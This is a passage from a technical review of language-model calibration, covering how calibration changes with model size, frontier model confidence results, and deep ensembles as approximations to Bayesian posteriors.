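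Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. An incentive to guess is also not quite the same as an incentive to be overconfident, because a model could answer every question and still have calibrated token probabilities, just as a student can guess while knowing it is a guess. Overconfidence arises when the grading also shapes the probabilities. Benchmark scores shape them indirectly, by influencing which models and methods developers keep, while reinforcement learning on verifiable answers shapes them directly because the right-or-wrong grade is the reward.

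## Whether larger models are better calibrated

The claim that larger language models are better calibrated dates from 2022. "Beyond the Imitation Game", which introduced the large collection of test tasks called BIG-bench, reported that calibration improved with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues confirmed the trend on the same tasks with their own models. Later work supports the claim for some ways of obtaining probabilities but not others. In base models, the probabilities of lettered answer options become better calibrated with size, but agreement among sampled answers does not. Calibration on long generated texts improves very slowly with size. Stated probabilities usually become better calibrated with size, but largely because larger models get more answers right.

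### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues compared four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. BIG-bench by default asks a model to write out its chosen option in full, but they listed the options under letters instead. In this format, ECE fell with model size in almost all cases. It also fell when the prompt contained five solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a reasoning test that language models of the time found difficult.

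These results depended on the answer options. When the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy dropped and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, but to choose "none of the above" it has to determine that all the others are wrong.

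Accuracy also rose with size, but it may not explain the better calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-bench tasks. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison is between tasks, not model sizes.

### Judging its own answers: P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge a single proposed answer. They first paired each correct option from the multiple-choice tests with a randomly chosen wrong one and asked the model whether each was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task, except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

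In a harder test, the model judged its own answers. It first answered a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A). This is a token probability, but it refers to the answer's correctness rather than its wording, so it isn't split among different phrasings of the same answer.

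Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short answers and less on long ones, such as computer programs.

Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost all cases, although their task was harder. Their mistakes are more plausible, whereas small models' answers were easier for any model to classify as right or wrong. Among answers with P(True) above 50%, accuracy was well above the model's overall accuracy, and the difference grew with size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

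### Predicting success from the question: P(IK)

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is an estimate of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made before it has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network for this estimate and trained it on the model's own results. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. They used log loss, a proper score, so the best output for that question was two-thirds.

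On new trivia questions, the smallest models had the highest calibration error and the larger ones were very well calibrated. On unfamiliar kinds of task, AUROC generally rose with size, and calibration tended to improve too, but it often remained poor. Most of the errors were underestimates, as in the Lambada results described earlier. A model can rank questions well on a new task and still assign them inaccurate probabilities. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and three other tasks brought the Brier score down to 0.042. This broader training also improved calibration on GSM8K word problems, which it did not include, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on them.

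P(IK) changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the difference of about 0.06 is small, and general difficulty may account for much of the rest.

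### Agreement among sampled answers

Calibration measured by sampled agreement does not show the same benefit from size. Nakkiran and colleagues looked for an effect of scale in the evaluations described earlier, using accuracy as a proxy for scale because developers often do not publish how much data and compute went into a model. Among base models that answered without a chain of thought, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Even models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were very well calibrated.

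This fits their theory, which does not explicitly depend on model size. A small model that gets few answers right can still be calibrated if it spreads its samples over many answers.

The result is compatible with the multiple-choice findings, which concern a different probability. The format may explain part of the difference, though this is a conjecture. To give calibrated probabilities to letters, a model has to read a list of options and match each one to its letter, which may be hard for a small model even when it can answer the question directly. The studies also differ in design, since Kadavath and colleagues compared a single series of models, while Nakkiran and colleagues pooled several families and measured scale indirectly.

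Results are less consistent for instruction-tuned models and chains of thought, since some combinations are overconfident and others underconfident. An overconfident model's calibration error can be at most $1-a$, where $a$ is its accuracy, which happens when it puts all its confidence in one answer. The maximum is therefore 0.6 at 40% accuracy and 0.1 at 90%. Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what this limit imposes. In the underconfident cases, error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, but they were unsure whether that pattern was robust.

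### The entropy of generated text

All of these tests concern the answer to a question. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied long passages of text, using a definition of calibration from earlier work. It compares two averages:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\big[-\ln \hat p(\hat y)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the model's own text}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\ln \hat p(y)\big]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}\;\Big| ,$$

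where $\hat p$ is the model, $\hat y$ is text that it generates and $y$ is human text from the distribution $p^*$. In practice the researchers divide both quantities by the number of tokens. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is while it writes, and log loss measures how badly it predicts real text. A calibrated model has as much uncertainty as its prediction errors warrant. Text with too much entropy becomes incoherent, and text with too little becomes repetitive.

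A base model can be calibrated for the next token of human text and still fail this test. The context in pretraining is always human writing, but during generation the model's own output becomes the context, and one odd token can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data. The next prediction is less certain, which makes further odd tokens more likely. Cao and colleagues found that entropy per token rose as base models generated more text, while log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

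To predict how this problem changes with scale, they analysed a much simpler model. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and that a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that appeared exactly once in its training data. With $m$ training tokens, the probability of this at each step is proportional to

$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}.$$

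If $\alpha = 1.5$, the exponent is −1/3, and a thousand times more data reduces the probability by a factor of ten. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces it, because rare tokens are so numerous that a larger training set keeps adding new ones that appear only once. The same may be true of rare ideas and phrases, which is why Cao and colleagues expected the argument to be relevant to real language models.

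The researchers tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). For each family, the researchers plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of model size and fitted a line. The slope of this line is the scaling exponent. The predictions assume that data and parameters grow in proportion.

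| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted: Llama 2, Pythia | Fitted: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The formula strictly requires $\alpha$ above 1, so the small positive prediction for WikiText is best read as "no improvement". For the newer families, the fitted exponents imply that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 26% less error on text and 55% less on code. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take $10^{10}$ times as much data.

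Calibration improves faster on code, as the simple model predicts, because code's token frequencies fall off more steeply and leave less probability for rare tokens. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. They suspect that the newer families scale better because their developers finish pretraining on cleaner and less varied data, but most developers do not publish enough detail to check this.

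Large models nevertheless write long, coherent replies, partly because developers sample at a lower temperature or use instruction tuning. Both methods lower the entropy but raise the log loss on human text, so the model gains coherence and loses some of the variety of human writing. In some of the largest models, instruction tuning left the entropy too low. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss if another model could accurately predict the entropy of the text still to come, but the procedure takes too much computation to use.

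### Why stated probabilities seem to improve

Much of the apparent benefit of size for stated probabilities can be explained by larger models answering more accurately while stating similarly high confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven instruction-tuned models for an answer and a whole-number confidence. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science. For every model on both sets, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, even when the model did no better than guessing.

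Suppose that models of three sizes all state 90% on every question. If their accuracies are 50%, 70% and 85%, their calibration errors are

$$|0.90-0.50| = 0.40,\qquad |0.90-0.70| = 0.20,\qquad |0.90-0.85| = 0.05 .$$

The largest model has one-eighth of the smallest model's calibration error, but its stated confidence is no more informative, since all three models have an AUROC of 0.5. A still larger model with 98% accuracy would have a calibration error of 0.08, because its accuracy would exceed the 90% confidence it always states.

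The Qwen2.5 results on ARC-Challenge come close to this pattern:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, calibration error rose even though accuracy improved, presumably because stated confidence also rose. AUROC increased at the larger sizes but remained modest. In the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model answered 89.2% of these questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

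If calibration error falls because accuracy approaches a fixed confidence, the error should rise again on harder questions. It did for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which had an error of 0.023 on ARC-Challenge and 0.129 on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 78.5%.

Temperature scaling cannot fix the calibration of the weakest models, because it can move a stated confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling could not reduce its calibration error below 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidences up or down, reduced the error to 0.060.

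A more direct check is to hold accuracy constant. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. It uses only questions on which all three gave the same answer, so each had an accuracy of 54.3%. Before any training to improve the models' uncertainty estimates, Brier scores worsened with each increase in size. Three models are little evidence, and the selection may exaggerate the effect. Keeping only shared answers raises a weak model's accuracy more than a strong model's, which makes the strong model look more overconfident by comparison. Still, the result does not support the idea that size improves confidence estimates independently of accuracy.

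*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), which compares several uncertainty methods, concludes that larger models tend to be better calibrated, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* cites four earlier papers with the same finding. That paper's own tests examine how confidence estimates behave when the wording of a question changes. They showed only a mild improvement with size, and it was inconsistent across methods and models.

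Average calibration error can also fall while differences between topics grow. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) found that, in several model families, miscalibration varied more between kinds of input as models grew. This may be because ability improves faster in some fields than in others. If confidence does not reflect those differences, it will match accuracy in some fields and remain too high in others.

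### Frontier models in 2026

Tests of frontier models' stated probabilities have produced very different results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of question answering by AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

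Calibration errors were larger on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated at filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest errors, at 0.12 to 0.13. Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time, so its relatively low error cannot have come from having equally high confidence in every answer and usually being right.

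Open research problems are harder still. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or had faulty statements. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

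The model ranked the conjectures better than it estimated their probabilities. AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. Its overconfidence probably looked worse because it had picked conjectures for their high estimated chances, and such a list will include many whose difficulty it had underestimated.

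The closest of these tests to a comparison by size comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know. They conclude that the larger model of each generation is better calibrated, because it has the lower Brier score. Their own figures for ECE are less consistent:

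| Larger and smaller model | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0%, 69.0% | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5%, 70.8% | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 82.7%, 55.3% | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 69.4%, 60.6% | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |

In two of the four pairs, the larger model has the higher ECE. The difference is larger than the variation between runs for Claude 4.5, but not for Gemini 2.5. The larger models have better Brier scores partly because they are more accurate. For Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the outcome variance alone accounts for about half of the difference in Brier score.

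Opus 4.6 used the whole range of stated confidence, and it was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. Most of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were either near 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, or above 80%. Some frontier models therefore do not show the constant confidence that Shen found in small ones, but size is not necessarily the cause. The models in each pair may differ in training as well as in size, and the amount of reasoning also matters. With the same underlying model, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at its standard one.

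## How an ensemble can stand in for a Bayesian posterior

Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated probabilities from one model all depend on one setting of its parameters. Training again from another random start would give a different network, often with a similar loss but different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and the output of one network does not show this variation. Bayesian statistics has a standard way to account for uncertainty about the parameters. A deep ensemble resembles it but is much simpler, and researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is.

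### Prior, likelihood, posterior and model average

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of a network. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data:

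$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'} .$$

The Bayesian model average is the prediction that results from averaging over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

Suppose only three parameter settings are possible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. An event has probability 0.9 under the first setting, 0.6 under the second and 0.1 under the third. The model average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. Someone who kept only the most probable setting would predict 0.9.

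Ordinary training keeps only one setting of the parameters. Minimising the log loss finds parameters with a high likelihood. Many developers also use weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameters. Up to a constant, this penalty is minus the logarithm of a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, so training with it leads to a mode (a local peak) of the posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) attribute the overconfidence of neural networks mainly to using only one of the many settings that fit the data. Averaging over settings makes little difference if the posterior has one narrow peak. It makes the most difference if many dissimilar networks explain the data about equally well, which they argue is usually the case for modern networks.

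No one can compute the integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference is one family of approximations. It fits a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, to the posterior, usually around a single mode.

### The deep ensemble algorithm

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a procedure that needs no prior and hardly changes normal training:

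1. Start $M$ networks of the same design from different random parameters. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
2. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, in its own random order, by minimising a proper score such as the log loss.
3. Average the networks' predicted probabilities with equal weights.

Researchers can also train the networks on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss, with the aim of making their predictions smoother. In older ensemble methods, each member was often trained on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, probably because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random initial weights and a random order of training data produced enough variety. Training even five large language models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers often vary only a LoRA on top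 of one shared network.

When the target is a number, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The variance of the pooled prediction is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, which measures how much the networks disagree, estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 1, both terms are 1 and the pooled variance is 2.

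Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. The Bayesian reading came from others. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set it out for networks trained with weight decay. Replace the posterior by equal point masses at the members' parameters $\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_M$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta(\theta - \hat\theta_m),$$

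where $\delta$ denotes a point mass. Inserting this into the formula for the Bayesian model average gives exactly the average in step 3.

An ensemble approximates the posterior only crudely, because its members are modes of the posterior, not samples from it. A sample falls in a region with probability equal to that region's share of the posterior. An optimiser stops at a peak, and which peak it reaches depends on where it started. The ensemble can therefore misrepresent both the width of each mode and the relative weights of different modes.

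### An ensemble with no spread

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, $\theta$, with the prior $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The only observation, 2, is $\theta$ plus normal noise of variance 1. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule adds the reciprocals of the variances, here 1 + 1 = 2, so the posterior variance is 1/2. The prior and the observation are equally informative, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and 2. The posterior is $N(1, \tfrac12)$.

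A member trained with weight decay minimises $(2-\theta)^2 + \theta^2$. This function has a single minimum at $\theta = 1$, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. All members therefore end at 1, however many there are, and their variance is zero. For a new observation, the Bayesian model average predicts $N(1, \tfrac32)$, while the ensemble predicts $N(1, 1)$.

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, saw this collapse when they fitted 50 networks to noisy points on a curve. Networks without hidden layers all became the same line, with or without weight decay, because the loss had only one minimum. Networks with hidden layers differed, but hardly at all near the training points, even where the data were very noisy. Their disagreement also became a worse guide to uncertainty as the networks grew. The researchers argue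 that the disagreement comes from random starting weights and random ordering of the training data, and that nothing in training adjusts it to match the uncertainty that remains given the data.

### Randomised priors

One remedy gives each member a slightly different training problem. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which each member receives its own random draw $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and its own copy $\tilde y$ of the data with fresh noise added. In the one-parameter example, the member minimises

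$$(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + (\theta - \tilde\theta)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta = \frac{\tilde y + \tilde\theta}{2}.$$

If the draws are $\tilde\theta = -0.6$ and $\tilde y = 2.8$, the member's estimate of $\theta$ is their average, 1.1. Across members, $\tilde y$ follows $N(2,1)$ and $\tilde\theta$ follows $N(0,1)$, so $\theta$ has mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Every member is an exact sample from the posterior. The spread also narrows correctly with more data. After ten observations, both the posterior and the members have a variance of 1/11.

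Both sources of randomness matter. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, studied ensembles that draw members towards random anchors from the prior but leave the data alone. The results for the one-parameter example are:

| What each member minimises | Distribution of the members |
|---|---|
| $(2-\theta)^2$, no prior | all at 2 |
| $(2-\theta)^2 + \theta^2$, weight decay | all at 1 |
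| $(2-\theta)^2 + (\theta-\tilde\theta)^2$, random anchors | $N(1, \tfrac14)$ |
| $(\tilde y-\theta)^2 + (\theta-\tilde\theta)^2$, random anchors and noisy data | $N(1, \tfrac12)$, the posterior |

With anchors alone, the mean is right but the variance is half of what it should be. Pearce and colleagues prove that when the prior and the likelihood are both normal in the parameters, the mean is correct and the variance is usually too small. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct the variance, and in this example a distribution with a variance of 2 instead of 1 would be enough. But finding the right width requires knowing how tightly the data constrain every parameter, which is infeasible for a neural network.

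Anchoring alone gives the exact posterior in two special cases. In the first, the data contain no information about a parameter. Each member keeps its anchor value, so the members reproduce the prior, which is also the correct posterior. In the second, parameters can compensate for one another, as when the data fix the sum of two parameters almost exactly but not their difference. Each member then moves to the nearest point with the right sum and keeps the difference it had at its anchor. Pearce and colleagues argue that large networks have many parameters of both kinds, which would explain why their ensembles looked more accurate in tests than the general result suggests.

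The proofs of exactness do not carry over to nonlinear networks. Deng and colleagues criticise the whole approach for relying on assumptions that rarely hold in deep learning, and for being poorly suited to classification. Osband and colleagues claim exactness only for linear models with normal noise, and treat it as a basic check that a method should pass. Their preferred version for deep networks adds a fixed, untrained random network to each member and trains only the rest. Training makes the members agree where there are data, while their different random networks make their predictions differ elsewhere. This matters in reinforcement learning because, when an agent has not yet found any reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves the agent no reason to explore.

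### An ensemble with the wrong weights

Now suppose a posterior has two narrow modes. The first holds 90% of the probability and the second 10%. Networks at the first mode give some event a probability of 0.2, and networks at the second give it 0.8. The Bayesian model average is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26 .$$

If random starts are equally likely to lead to either mode, a large ensemble splits evenly between them and predicts $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. Adding members brings the prediction closer to 0.5, not to 0.26. Small ensembles are also erratic, since five members have a 1 in 16 chance of all reaching the same mode and showing no disagreement.

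If the true probability is 0.26, the expected log loss is 0.57 for the Bayesian model average and 0.69 for the evenly divided ensemble. A single network has an expected loss of 0.58 at the first, larger mode and 1.25 at the second. The ensemble does better than the average of its members, 0.92, but worse than a single network at the larger mode.

Weighting the members by how well they fit would not reliably solve this, because a mode's share of the posterior probability depends on the width of its peak as well as the height. If both peaks were equally high but the first were nine times as wide, the first mode would hold nine times as much probability. The two networks would still have the same regularised training loss, so weights based on that loss would leave the prediction at 0.5.

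### What plain ensembles converge to

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove that the two-mode example is typical. Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of random starts, $m_i$ a local minimum of the loss, and $\Theta_i$ its basin of attraction, the set of starts from which training ends at $m_i$. As training continues, the distribution of each member converges to

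$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i} .$$

In the ensemble's limiting distribution, the weight of a minimum is the probability that a random start falls in its basin, regardless of how low the minimum is or how much of the posterior surrounds it. The limit is therefore not the Bayesian posterior. It generally does not minimise the average loss either, because some members stop at poor local minima. The theorem assumes separate minima, whereas those of real networks often form continuous regions, but Wild and colleagues note that the limit would still depend on the starting distribution.

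They trace the difference to a missing term. Consider choosing a whole distribution $Q$ over parameters, instead of one setting, to minimise

$$L(Q) = \int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P),$$

where $\ell$ is minus the log-likelihood, $P$ is the prior, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. With $\lambda = 1$, the unique minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. With $\lambda = 0$, only the average loss remains, and following its gradient amounts to training independent networks from random starts. This is the deep ensemble.

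The one-parameter example makes the role of the regulariser visible. If $Q$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, then at $\lambda = 1$, apart from a constant,

$$L = \tfrac12\big[(2-m)^2 + s^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[m^2 + s^2 - \ln s^2\big] .$$

The minimum is at $m = 1$ and $s^2 = \tfrac12$, which is the exact posterior. Without the second bracket, the minimum is at $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 0$. Weight decay supplies only the $m^2 + s^2$ in that bracket, so it moves the mean to 1 but leaves the variance at zero. The remaining term, $-\ln s^2$, keeps the distribution from collapsing to a point because it grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

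Adding the full regulariser means adding weight decay and random noise to every training step. The members then converge to the posterior if training goes on forever. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with this noisy kind and with a third kind whose members also repel one another, but no method won consistently across eight regression datasets. They attribute this to an ensemble having far fewer members than the loss has minima. In their illustration, the loss had 2,000 minima and the ensemble had 20 members. Sixteen of the members each ended alone in a minimum, at almost the same place whichever method was used. Noise moved a member around within its minimum but not to another one, so the guarantee of eventual convergence had no practical effect.

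### Repulsive ensembles

Another way to prevent collapse is to push members apart during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, change the update of member $i$ to

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \epsilon\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \ln p(\theta_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right], \qquad k(\theta_i,\theta_j) = e^{-\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2/h},$$

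where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $h$ sets the range of the repulsion. The gradient of the log posterior pulls each member towards a mode, as in ordinary training. The fraction estimates how the density of members changes around $\theta_i$, and subtracting it moves the member towards less crowded parameters. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that, with infinitely many members, these updates reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, and the ensemble converges to it.

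With few members, the result depends heavily on $h$. In the one-parameter example, two members with $h = 0.5$ settle at about 0.63 and 1.37. Their variance is 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the posterior. If $h$ is 1 or more, the repulsion is too weak to keep them apart and both end at 1, as in a plain ensemble.

Distance between parameters can also misrepresent how much two networks differ. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes, so two ensemble members can have distant parameters and make identical predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a small regression problem, this represented the uncertainty between clusters of data better than repulsion between parameters did.

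They expect repulsion between ensemble members to become more necessary as networks grow. Larger networks are less sensitive to their starting point, and earlier work they cite found that an ensemble's error approaches that of a single network as the number of parameters increases. Wild and colleagues' results suggest instead that members already occupy separate minima, so repulsion would add little. Both observations may be correct, because networks at separate minima can still compute similar functions.

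### The case for ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging

Wilson and Izmailov argue that an ensemble should be judged by how accurately it estimates the integral that defines the Bayesian model average, even though its members are not posterior samples. Networks in the same basin of attraction often make similar predictions, so a hundred samples from one basin may give an estimate little better than one sample would. A few networks from different basins can cover more of the functions that explain the data. On this view, an ensemble may approximate the Bayesian average better than variational methods that describe a single basin in detail. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) draws the same conclusion from the strong results of deep ensembles and takes those results as encouragement for Bayesian methods.

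The two-mode example suggests when an ensemble can stand in for the posterior. If the first mode holds a share $w$ of the posterior, the Bayesian model average is $0.8 - 0.6w$. An ensemble that divides evenly between the modes predicts 0.5, and a method that describes only the first mode predicts 0.2. The ensemble is closer if $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the single-mode method is closer if $w$ is larger. At $w = 0.9$, their errors are 0.24 and 0.06. The case for ensembles is therefore strongest when no mode dominates, and the theory alone cannot establish whether this holds for a trained network.

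The missing width is easier to fix than the wrong weights. Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, fits a normal distribution around each member and averages over samples from all of them. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble, but prediction takes more computation because it runs many more networks. On blurred images, MultiSWAG had a lower log loss than deep ensembles, especially when the blur was severe. Hoffmann and Elster add the widths after training, using only the last layer of each network. They point out that the missing width may be hard to notice when noise dominates the total uncertainty. After ten observations in the one-parameter example, the correct variance for a new observation is 1.09. The plain ensemble gives 1, which is close to the correct total but omits all of the epistemic part. Both methods still give every member equal weight, so neither would change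 the prediction of 0.5 in the two-mode example.

Wilson and Izmailov also argue that deep ensembles respond to more data as a Bayesian average does. They expect the ensemble's members to converge on one explanation as the posterior concentrates on it. Wild and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose more data raise the first mode's share to 99.9%. The Bayesian model average then falls to about 0.2, but the ensemble stays at 0.5 if the second mode is still a local minimum and half of the random starts still end there.

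### Exactly Bayesian under a learned prior

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that deep ensembles average over an exact posterior. In empirical Bayes, the prior is learned from the data, here by choosing the one that gives the data the highest average likelihood. If any prior is allowed, the best choice puts all its probability on parameter settings with the maximum likelihood, for example as a set of point masses. Since these settings all explain the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. If the ensemble members are such settings and have equal weights, a simple average over them is the exact Bayesian model average.

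The proof is correct under its assumptions, one of which is that every member reaches the global maximum of the likelihood. But it also covers ensembles that estimate uncertainty very poorly. In the one-parameter example, the learned prior puts all its probability on $\theta = 2$, so the posterior has no uncertainty left. A single network at a maximum also counts as exactly Bayesian in this sense. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong because it makes the inference trivial, and that their theorem doesn't determine which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates. They see no contradiction with Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior in advance. The disagreement over whether ensembles are Bayesian is partly about whether a prior may depend on the data. The version with a fixed prior is more informative about how much to trust an ensemble's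 probabilities, because its posterior can differ from the ensemble.

### Being Bayesian and being calibrated

An exact Bayesian prediction is calibrated if its assumptions are true. If the parameters in a long series of problems are drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood, the Bayesian model average is the true probability of each outcome given the data. Events to which it gives 70% therefore happen 70% of the time. This calibration holds over the whole series, but it may not hold for a particular value of the parameters.

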